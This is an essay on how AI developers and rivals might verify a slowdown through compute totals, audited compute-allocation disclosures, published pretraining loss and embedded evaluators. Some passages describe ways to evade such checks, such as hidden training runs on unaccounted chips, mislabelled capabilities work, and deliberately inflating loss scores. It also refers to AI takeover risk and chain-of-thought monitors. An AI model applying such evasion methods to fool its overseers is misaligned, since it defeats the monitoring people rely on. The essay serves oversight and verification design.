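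A larger gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, using 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.34 trillion tokens, using 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP. The two totals differ by only about 3%, so they would not have shown a rival that Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests and took much less compute to run.

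*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a developer that held its training compute constant for a year would end up with the equivalent of 2.8 times as much (1.8 to 5.3 times across the interval). To hold capability constant, a cap on training compute would therefore have to halve about every eight months, though the exact rate needed would be uncertain.

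By the same arithmetic, a developer that postpones a training run by six weeks gains the equivalent of about 13% more compute. The rate may have changed since 2023, especially at companies whose models now do much of the research.

Some training improvements that work on small models don't work on large ones. Meta found that finishing the training of its 8-billion-parameter model on a small amount of high-quality mathematical data raised its score on a set of school-level problems by 24%, but the same method did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model. A rival therefore can't assume that efficiency gains from small experiments will carry over to the developer's next flagship model. Still, Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, and it is hard to see how publishing total compute could solve that problem. The developer would also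 have to reveal its training methods, which are the secrets it most wants to keep from competitors.

### Totals for a whole company

A company could instead publish the total compute it used in each fixed period, such as each quarter. The total would include experiments, abandoned runs and unreleased models, and nobody would need to argue about where one run ends and the next begins.

OpenAI has come closest to publishing its total training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time, though it gave the figures in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 40% utilization, a fleet of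 that size could in principle do all of Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining in about 15 hours.

Epoch AI's estimates for the other companies are rougher because they are based partly on financial filings and analysts' figures. Epoch puts Anthropic at 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind at 1.58 million. DeepMind's range is wide, from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else.

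Capacity figures also don't measure use. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is what its chips could draw, and a company that left a third of its chips idle for a month would report the same number. A quarterly total in FLOP or chip-hours would be more informative.

Even then, the total would combine research with service to customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. Customers may account for all of a rise in the total, and if the total stays flat, the company may have cut service to make room for a bigger training run. Growth makes the total even harder to interpret, because a fast-growing company could devote a shrinking share of its chips to research and still do far more research every year. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according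 to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. To tell these cases apart, a rival needs to know how the company divided its compute among uses.

A company-wide total at least limits how much compute the company could have used in secret. The imaginary cluster from the first section, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, can do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. If its owner can show what 2.5 × 10^26 of that was for, only 0.5 × 10^26 remains, which isn't enough for a hidden run of 10^26. Scher and Thiergart call a version of this method compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the register, perhaps by re-running some of the work, and the owner argues that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

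The ceiling has to be very tight for a frontier company. Over one quarter, 1% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would come to about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Llama 3.1 405B's entire pretraining used. A developer could also split a training run across quarters by saving the weights at the end of March and resuming in April, so a rival would have to add up the unexplained compute over many quarters.

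### Which claims a total can support

A published total is most useful for a promise about size, such as "we have not trained any model above 10^27 FLOP". Some competitors could partly check the total. A cloud supplier can compare it with the chip-hours it sold, although in Anthropic's case Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have to pool their records to cover most of the compute. A competitor that trains models of similar size also knows roughly how capable a model trained with 10^27 FLOP should be, and would be suspicious if the released model were much better than that. But better algorithms might explain the difference, so it would not prove that the developer had broken its promise.

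A compute total can't support the claim that a developer postponed a run. The model that Anthropic postponed to January could have the same total as if training had begun in November. The public would also probably learn the total only after the model's release, long after competitors had decided whether to slow down too. The totals for the two models that Anthropic released in November wouldn't show the delay either, since it trained them beforehand.

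Only a very large cut in compute would be convincing evidence that a developer's capabilities are growing more slowly. Epoch AI argues that a company with a tenth of its competitors' compute probably couldn't keep up by copying their ideas. If a developer's company-wide total fell to that level, a competitor could be fairly sure that the developer would fall behind. A 20% cut would be offset by a few months of normal efficiency gains. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to making a large enough cut, since compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

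A foreign government would find even a tenfold cut by one company much less reassuring. The chips Anthropic gave up would still exist, and another American developer could rent them the next day. The Chinese government would want a total for all American developers, checked by someone other than an American cloud company.

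## Publishing how compute is divided among uses, and having it audited

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes some figures on how the company divides its research compute between safety and other work. It also covers how much of the company's AI R&D its Claude models perform and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

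Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D during a sample week, 13–20 July, went to safety work. For R&D that AI itself drives, the share was about 12%. If that work is part of the same total, it used at most about half of all R&D compute, because 12% of any larger portion would exceed the 6% that went to safety overall. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, interpretability studies what happens inside them, and evaluation tests what they can do and how they behave.

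Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic called both figures conservative and warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research needs experts more than chips. Anthropic also acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for producing such figures. A competitor that published 12% might therefore be doing more safety research than Anthropic, or might just be counting more generously.

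One week is also a short sample. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week, while capabilities researchers use 94 in a week with a large training run and 44 in a week without one. The safety share would rise from 6% in the first week to 12% in the second, although safety researchers used the same amount of compute. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, which would help. It also plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. METR, the first evaluator with a long stay inside the company, arrived about three weeks after the sample week ended.

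The percentages also leave out the compute used to serve customers, so it is hard to infer a company's pace from them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company takes extra safety compute from customers rather than from capabilities research, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In the model's baseline case, doing this early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result from the best policy tested that also cuts capabilities research. A company could therefore have good reason to raise its safety share a lot without slowing down, and a rival would be wrong to take that rise as a sign of restraint.

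### From job records to a published split

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a design for a fuller report, which it calls a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). A company would regularly report how it divided all of its compute among uses, and an outside auditor would check the report. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out four steps: logging, classification, disclosure and verification.

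The company first builds a database that records the chip-hours, chip type and time window of every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, it also records the owner, the code, the datasets, and links to the AI agent that started the job and to any agents or jobs that the job started. These links matter because agents now start much of the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If a researcher asks an agent for one experiment and the agent launches fifty jobs, an auditor can follow the links back to the original request.

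For inference, the entry records the account, the model, the number of tokens and normally a transcript. It also records whether a customer's exchanges are later used in training. Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the company keeps no copy of their conversations, so an auditor has to classify those exchanges from the remaining fields.

The company then converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Anthropic runs Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so the conversion rates can change the result. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s doing capabilities R&D and 50,000 newer chips serving customers. Capabilities R&D takes 50% of its compute if it counts each newer chip as two H100s, but 40% if it counts each as three, even though the chips and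 their uses are the same. This is why Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion rates.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle: spare chips waiting to replace failed ones, chips that were down, and new racks not yet in use. An auditor has to check this category too, because the company could have used those chips for something else.

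Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company that isn't slowing down. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) shows the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities R&D.

| Use of compute | Before | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer exchanges that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
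| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer exchanges that feed into training count toward capabilities, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. In the first column, non-capabilities work takes 4 of the 68 points of R&D, or about 6%, which happens to match Anthropic's figure for July. The example also shows why that figure is a poor guide to pace. If the company moved 5 points from customers to safety research, non-capabilities work would rise to 9 of 73 points, about 12% of R&D, while capabilities R&D stayed at 64% of all compute.

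The second column would be much better evidence of restraint, but only if the rival also knows the company's total compute. If this imaginary company's total grew fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, 19% of next year's compute would equal 76% of this year's, and the company would be doing more capabilities research than before its supposed slowdown.

The company might publish a report every two weeks, giving the split, the method, the conversion rates, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error. The report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would draw at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the non-capabilities compute were mislabelled, 30 independent draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 1% were mislabelled, the chance would be 26%,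 though a year of such reports would almost certainly include one. Readers would still have to recognize from a short description that the project was mislabelled.

Dean and Larsen want developers to publish the report somewhere that false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish, and move as soon as possible to something with real liability, such as financial disclosures. Anthropic's prospectus, which carries such liability, already allows a rough cross-check. Tom's Hardware calculates from it that at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and at least $5.93 billion, about 66%, went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic reported that half its compute served customers in those months, it would need a good explanation. However, the prospectus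 measures compute in dollars rather than chip-hours and doesn't separate safety research from capabilities research.

The auditor then has to confirm that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed split (correctness) and that the company isn't using compute the auditor can't see (completeness), as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

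### What counts as capabilities work

The published split depends heavily on which compute the company counts as advancing capabilities. Dean and Larsen include any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also makes models safer. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and internal inference in support of any of these. They admit that they can't define the category crisply, but their priority is that a company can't do much to advance capabilities with compute it has put in the other category.

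*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a more detailed definition and sets three tests for it. First, restricting the compute used for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the slowdown should hold even if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the restriction. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

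The simplest definition that passes all three would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they think companies should be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capabilities total, but would drop either exclusion if it proved too hard to apply.

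When in doubt, they prefer to classify work as capabilities, because mislabeling harmless work does less damage to a slowdown than missing work that speeds up AI progress. They also regard activities that use very little compute as negligible, whatever their label.

Under these rules, compute used for a customer's conversation with a model counts as serving customers, unless the company later trains on the conversation or a paraphrase of it. Then it counts toward capabilities. Compute a model uses to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning also counts toward capabilities, even though it is inference, because its purpose is to build a more capable model. Compute used by a safety researcher's coding agent does not count toward capabilities if the research has no significant effect on them.

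Other work is harder to classify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and would count as capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's rule. A test for dangerous skills could count as safety work when the company uses it to decide whether to release a model, but as capabilities work when researchers use it to choose between training recipes. The job might look identical in the database in both cases, so the auditor would have to find out who used the results.

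A broad definition therefore gives a company under a cap a reason to drop research that helps both safety and capabilities, since every chip-hour spent on it is one fewer for building the next model. The rule about small activities can miss an important idea that comes from an experiment on a few chips, but testing that idea at scale takes a lot of compute, which would appear in the capabilities total. Anthropic's 6% might also shrink under the broad definition, since some of its alignment and evaluation work probably improves its models.

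A definition that every company shares is probably more useful to a competitor than a perfect one. If two companies misclassify instruction-following research in the same way, the competitor can still compare their figures. Even honest figures could mislead if each company used its own definition.

### How much a cap on capabilities compute might slow development

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to set up a more durable policy. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail of the proposal.

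The size of the delay depends on how strongly progress depends on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Software progress here means better algorithms and training methods, and labor includes work done by AI. This isn't Larsen and Dean's own calculation, but it gives a sense of whether a year is plausible. Going from 66% of compute to 15% leaves capabilities researchers with about 23% of what they had. If labor stays the same, the speed of progress falls to

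0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.52,

or about half. Work that would have taken a year then takes nearly two. A one-year delay would therefore fit an intelligence explosion that was otherwise about a year away in January 2027.

The assumption that labor stays the same is doubtful, though, because AI agents do a growing share of the research and run on the same chips. Dean and Larsen count internal inference that supports capabilities research as capabilities compute, so the cap would apply to the agents too. If AI did all the research, both terms in the formula would fall to 23%, and so would the speed of progress. A year's work would then take more than four years. But researchers with less compute would presumably drop their least promising experiments first, and so lose less than the formula implies.

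Tadepalli's main argument supports using R&D compute as a measure of pace. METR's report on Anthropic attributed 80% of the company's acceleration over the past year to AI itself. Tadepalli points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. After accounting for that extra compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If he is right, a rival could learn a lot about a developer's pace from its R&D compute, and a developer that cut that compute would slow down noticeably.

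This also matters for judging a postponed training run. Lifland warns that if a company delays its runs but not its research, it builds up a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden burst of progress when training resumes. In the meantime, China could steal those improvements, or they could spread to other developers. Anthropic's delay to January carries this risk. A published compute split for November and December could show whether the company used the freed chips for more capabilities experiments.

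### How large an error the audit would leave

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its compute split out of openness has little to gain from distorting it, but the temptation is much stronger once a cap limits how fast the company can build its next model.

Errors can enter through the logs, the conversion between chips and the classification. Dean and Larsen worry most about capabilities work that the company does on compute outside its own accounts or files under another label. They recommend that each report explicitly state that the company is doing neither. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. If a team knows that one label uses up a scarce allowance and another doesn't, it will tend to choose the second when it is unsure.

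Executives could still lie, and groups inside the company could deceive their own leaders. But Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board with legal exposure would check a good deal themselves before signing. This seems plausible, since companies already check their accounts this way.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. Companies have yet to adopt the procedure, so a rival should treat the number as a target, but it still helps in working out what such an audit could show. If it means 6 points of the company's total compute, a company that reported 19% for capabilities R&D might really be at 25%, which is still far below 64%. Passing the audit would be strong evidence of a large reallocation, because a company racing at full speed could hardly pass it.

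The audit would be much weaker evidence of compliance with an exact limit. Under a 15% cap on capabilities compute, a company that reported 15% might be at 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. The audit also could not rule out a secret training run within that six-point gap. Over one quarter, 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would supply nearly nine times the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. To rule out a run of that size, a rival would also need other evidence, such as technical proof of what the clusters had computed.

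Lifland would like the auditors to have government support. That would probably reassure American competitors, but it could make Beijing trust the audit less. Beijing would also have to add up the possible errors at every American company.

### Does nearly every pacing scheme need such audits?

Lifland claims, with medium confidence, that VCAD is crucial to nearly every pacing proposal less extreme than switching off the chips. He argues that every scheme must be able to restrict something, if only to penalize a company that fails to meet a safety standard. A company can evade nearly any restriction by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored chips, so someone has to account for all the chips and what they are used for.

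The argument works well for a delay on internal use. To verify Anthropic's 14-day embargo, an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job used the new model for capabilities research. This would require a full account of the company's compute and a way to classify research. The auditor would also have to check that the company wasn't doing the prohibited research with commercially available models, including those of other companies.

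In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues instead suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once AI crosses a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research, toward making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Capability tests are enough to check whether AI has crossed a threshold, but checking that companies have moved resources requires a breakdown of their compute use. VCAD's categories may be too coarse for this, since they don't distinguish the riskiest capabilities research from the rest.

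OpenAI's approach fits the claim least well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pacing development through safety reviews at each stage, pauses in internal training, and decisions to hold back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can see that a model isn't on sale. An evaluator with enough access could read a safety review and test the model it covers without knowing how OpenAI divides its compute. To verify a pause in training, the evaluator would need to know what was running on all of OpenAI's chips, but not to decide whether each experiment counted as safety or capabilities research.

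Lifland's claim is therefore stronger for one half of VCAD than for the other. Nearly any scheme that restricts what happens inside a company needs a complete account of its chips and some record of what they were running. The split between capabilities and other research is essential only where the rule depends on that distinction, as a 15% cap and Anthropic's embargo do. Lifland allows that VCAD may not be needed for a delayed training run, but argues that it is still highly desirable because of the software overhang.

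He also considers publication less essential than the audit, because a regulator could enforce a cap using confidential figures. That is true of a legal cap, but no regulator enforces a voluntary slowdown. If a developer wants competitors to slow down too, they have to see the results, or at least hear from an auditor they trust that the share of its compute going to capabilities has fallen.

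## Publishing pretraining loss

An audited compute split would show a rival how much compute a developer uses for capabilities research, but not how much its models improve as a result. Pretraining loss measures part of that improvement. It is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it didn't see in training, so lower is better. Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

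### From probabilities to a score

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first word and gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the tester notes the probability it gave to "really". The tester does the same for "like" and "chocolate", takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. If the three probabilities were 50%, 90% and 20%, the log-perplexity would be

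(0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.80.

A better model that gave "chocolate" 30% instead of 20% would score 0.67.

Perplexity is the same measure without the logarithm. A model that narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and one that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains. Their log-perplexities are about 2.3 and 0.

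Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, better data or a better design. It therefore reflects efficiency gains that compute totals miss, such as the one that let Chinchilla outperform Gopher. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that pretraining its MAI-2 Base model was 4 to 12 times more efficient, measured in FLOP, than pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. If even the lower figure is right, a rival who compared only the two compute totals would badly underestimate Microsoft's model.

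Loss alone doesn't show whether an improvement came from better methods or a larger training run. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which would distinguish the two. Competitors would want the same information, so a developer has good reason to keep either its loss or its training FLOP private.

### OpenAI's disclosure of 22 November

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models (models after pretraining but before post-training) from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one unreleased model. The figures appeared in "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The test data is code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot that the company held out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining progress. He left out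 GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities.

The middle column below converts each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could converse fluently |
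| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A later model began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki's first reason for publishing pretraining loss is that ordinary benchmarks go out of date. Most modern tests would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the older ones. OpenAI has tracked loss through all these generations, and Pachocki wants developers to use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

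His second reason is that AI may soon speed up pretraining research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 suddenly began producing groundbreaking results. Pachocki thinks that a similarly sudden run of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. Those advances would show up in the loss whether people or AI had made them.

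He admits that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but says the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times.

Pachocki also proposes *common limits*, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes out before answering. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date. One practical advantage of loss is that developers track it throughout a training run, so they could stop as the model approached the limit, whereas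 many capability tests are useful only on a finished model.

None of this shows that OpenAI has slowed down. Its chart shows progress accelerating steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in small part to automation. A racing developer could have published the same chart. The post shows some willingness to be measured, but Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI may have published it to stay in the news and become the reference point for everyone else.

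The disclosure might even encourage competitors to speed up. Raschka took the chart as evidence that pretraining still yields improvements, and he expects the big developers to keep investing in it. A competitor unsure whether to pay for a larger run could draw the same conclusion.

### How other developers answered

Microsoft responded with a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, HeadTopics reports. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so the scores are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, also promised to share the company's pretraining progress on a common set of test data.

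This is a useful demonstration, but Microsoft is an unusual competitor. It owns shares in OpenAI, is its main cloud partner, and has a license to its models and products until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). OpenAI let Microsoft use its private code as test data, which it would probably not do for Google or Anthropic. Microsoft also revealed less than a leading developer would have, since its score was well behind OpenAI's best.

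Other developers were slower to respond. Hindustan Times reported that figures from other labs were not available, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it describes another developer agreeing to the proposal. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low score does not prove accuracy. This is true, because a model can predict false statements well if its test data is full of them, but it does not address the proposal for common limits.

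Anthropic had a legal reason to be careful. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, three days before OpenAI's post, as Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports. It was therefore in a quiet period until 14 December. Newly listed companies say little that could affect their share price during this period, for fear of breaking securities rules. Section 11 of the US Securities Act also lets investors sue if a company's registration document, which includes the prospectus, omitted important information it had to disclose. If Anthropic had published a loss curve in November, investors could have asked why it wasn't in the prospectus and challenged every choice behind the numbers.

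Despite these rules, Amodei's essay of 30 November, published during the quiet period, gave dates for Anthropic's postponed pretraining run. But the prospectus had already disclosed a delay, while a loss curve would have been new information about the quality of Anthropic's models. A rival should therefore infer little from Anthropic's failure to publish one before 14 December. Withholding it after that date would be more informative, though Anthropic could still be sued over the prospectus once the quiet period had ended.

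Outsiders can measure the loss of some Chinese models even if the developers don't publish it, because anyone can download an open base model and calculate its loss on any text. This works only after release, so the US government could not use it to learn what a Chinese company was currently training.

### Different tokenizers and bits per byte

Comparing developers' losses per token can be misleading because most developers don't share a tokenizer. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, Anthropic's models would look much closer to the limit than equally good OpenAI models. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and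 that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard. Davidmanheim answers that a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave other companies to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

The usual adjustment is to measure *bits per byte*. A byte is a unit of stored text, about one English letter, and its size doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The tester adds up the loss over the whole text, converts it from natural logarithms to bits, and divides by the number of bytes:

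bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) ÷ (number of bytes × 0.693).

Suppose two developers test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of code. The first developer's tokenizer splits the code into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token, which gives 200 ÷ 693 ≈ 0.289 bits per byte. The second developer's tokenizer splits it into 320 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.65, which gives 208 ÷ 693 ≈ 0.300. The second model has a much lower loss per token but is slightly worse at predicting the code.

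*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a benchmark of how well models predict many kinds of text, recommends that developers use the same token vocabulary where they can and compare bits per byte where they can't. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) proposes another way to correct for differences between tokenizers, and uses it to show that Llama Scout is substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters.

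Neither correction accounts for differences in the data. A model trained on other OpenAI code will predict OpenAI's code unusually well because it has learned the company's habits and internal libraries. An equally capable Anthropic model would score worse. A common test would therefore need many kinds of text that no participant had written. Every participant would also have to use the same text, since a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

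### What the score can miss

The most serious objection is that loss covers only pretraining. OpenAI's own chart shows GPT-5.2 at about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, even though reasoning and other post-training had made OpenAI's models far more capable by then. (OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the chart doesn't correct for that, the change could explain part of the flat stretch.) A rival who took a flat loss curve as evidence of restraint would have believed that OpenAI made no progress from 2023 to 2025.

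Pachocki lists this weakness himself, and his proposal allows for "other measurements" alongside perplexity. He defends the focus on pretraining by arguing that it creates the latent abilities that post-training draws out. But Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, asks whether OpenAI means to leave all post-training unrestricted. Like Lifland, he worries about a software overhang, and he thinks a developer would probably abandon its slowdown if China stole the unused improvements. He would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models. Davidmanheim agrees that limiting only pretraining is fundamentally insufficient.

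A second weakness is that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, or floor. Some choices in code, such as variable names, are arbitrary, so no model can predict code perfectly. Suppose a developer's loss falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.50, the developer has removed a third of the avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.65, it has removed two-thirds. Pachocki expects the loss curve to flatten near the floor even as each small reduction brings a larger leap in intelligence. A rival could easily mistake that flattening for a slowdown.

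OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the shape of its curve is an artifact of the measurement. A small test makes the score noisy. If errors on single tokens typically vary by about 1.5 around their average, a test of 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.015. The true score of a model that measured 0.70 could plausibly be from 0.67 to 0.73, a range wider than Pachocki's whole window. A million tokens would cut the standard error to 0.0015. The noise matters less for comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because an unusually difficult file raises all of their scores.

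Developers could also manipulate the score. Under a common limit, they would want their models to look worse than they are, rather than better as on an ordinary benchmark. Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the capabilities that matter. For example, a developer could reduce every probability its model gives by 5% and spread the total removed evenly over the whole vocabulary. This would raise a score of 0.68 to about 0.73, but the model would still rank every token in the same order, and the developer could undo the change at any time. Davidmanheim accepts that sabotage is trivial on a known dataset, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives.

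### What an outsider would need to confirm a value

Only OpenAI and Microsoft can currently check the scores they have published. An outside party would need the base model's weights, or at least an API that returns the base model's probability for each correct token. It would also need the tokenizer to count tokens correctly. Access to the commercial model would not be enough, because post-training changes the probabilities.

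Calculating the loss takes little compute. MAI-2 Base has 80 billion active parameters, so testing it on a million tokens takes about 2 × (80 × 10^9) × 10^6 = 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 can do in about seven minutes at 40% utilization.

Choosing the text is harder, because the model may have trained on it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes three ways test data can leak into training. Developers may scrape published tests from the internet, train on the public material the tests were made from, or store the questions that testers send to their models. Private code mostly avoids the first two problems, but programmers copy old code into new files, so a later model may have trained on near-copies of OpenAI's snapshot. The outsider could search the training data for such copies, or use text written after training ended. Fresh text would also make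 it harder for a developer to sabotage its score on one known dataset. An evaluator who had the weights could also test for the 5% trick by checking whether a simple rescaling of the probabilities sharply lowered the loss.

A competitor would probably accept a score from an evaluator that both companies trusted, without seeing the code or the weights. A foreign government might want to supply some of the test text itself, so that the developer couldn't prepare for it. Neither could tell from the test whether the developer had withheld a better model from the evaluator. OpenAI chose to include one internal model in its chart, and outsiders can't tell whether that was its best.

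## Independent evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer, including a company laptop and internal tools. Working inside the company for weeks gives her a reasonable chance of finding out whether it has kept back a better model, which she couldn't know from testing only the models it hands over. She could also see whether a postponed training run has begun and what the company is using the chips for instead. She could tell rivals that a pause is real without publishing the figures behind that conclusion, so embedding might reveal fewer of the developer's secrets than publishing its compute split or pretraining loss would.

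### What the companies promised and what they set up

Soon after Amodei's pledge of 12 September, Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The staff will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values, and Anthropic pays for their work (CNBC, 2026).

On 15 October Anthropic described a second arrangement, with six people from METR. They have access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic employees may tell them whatever they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*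 (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

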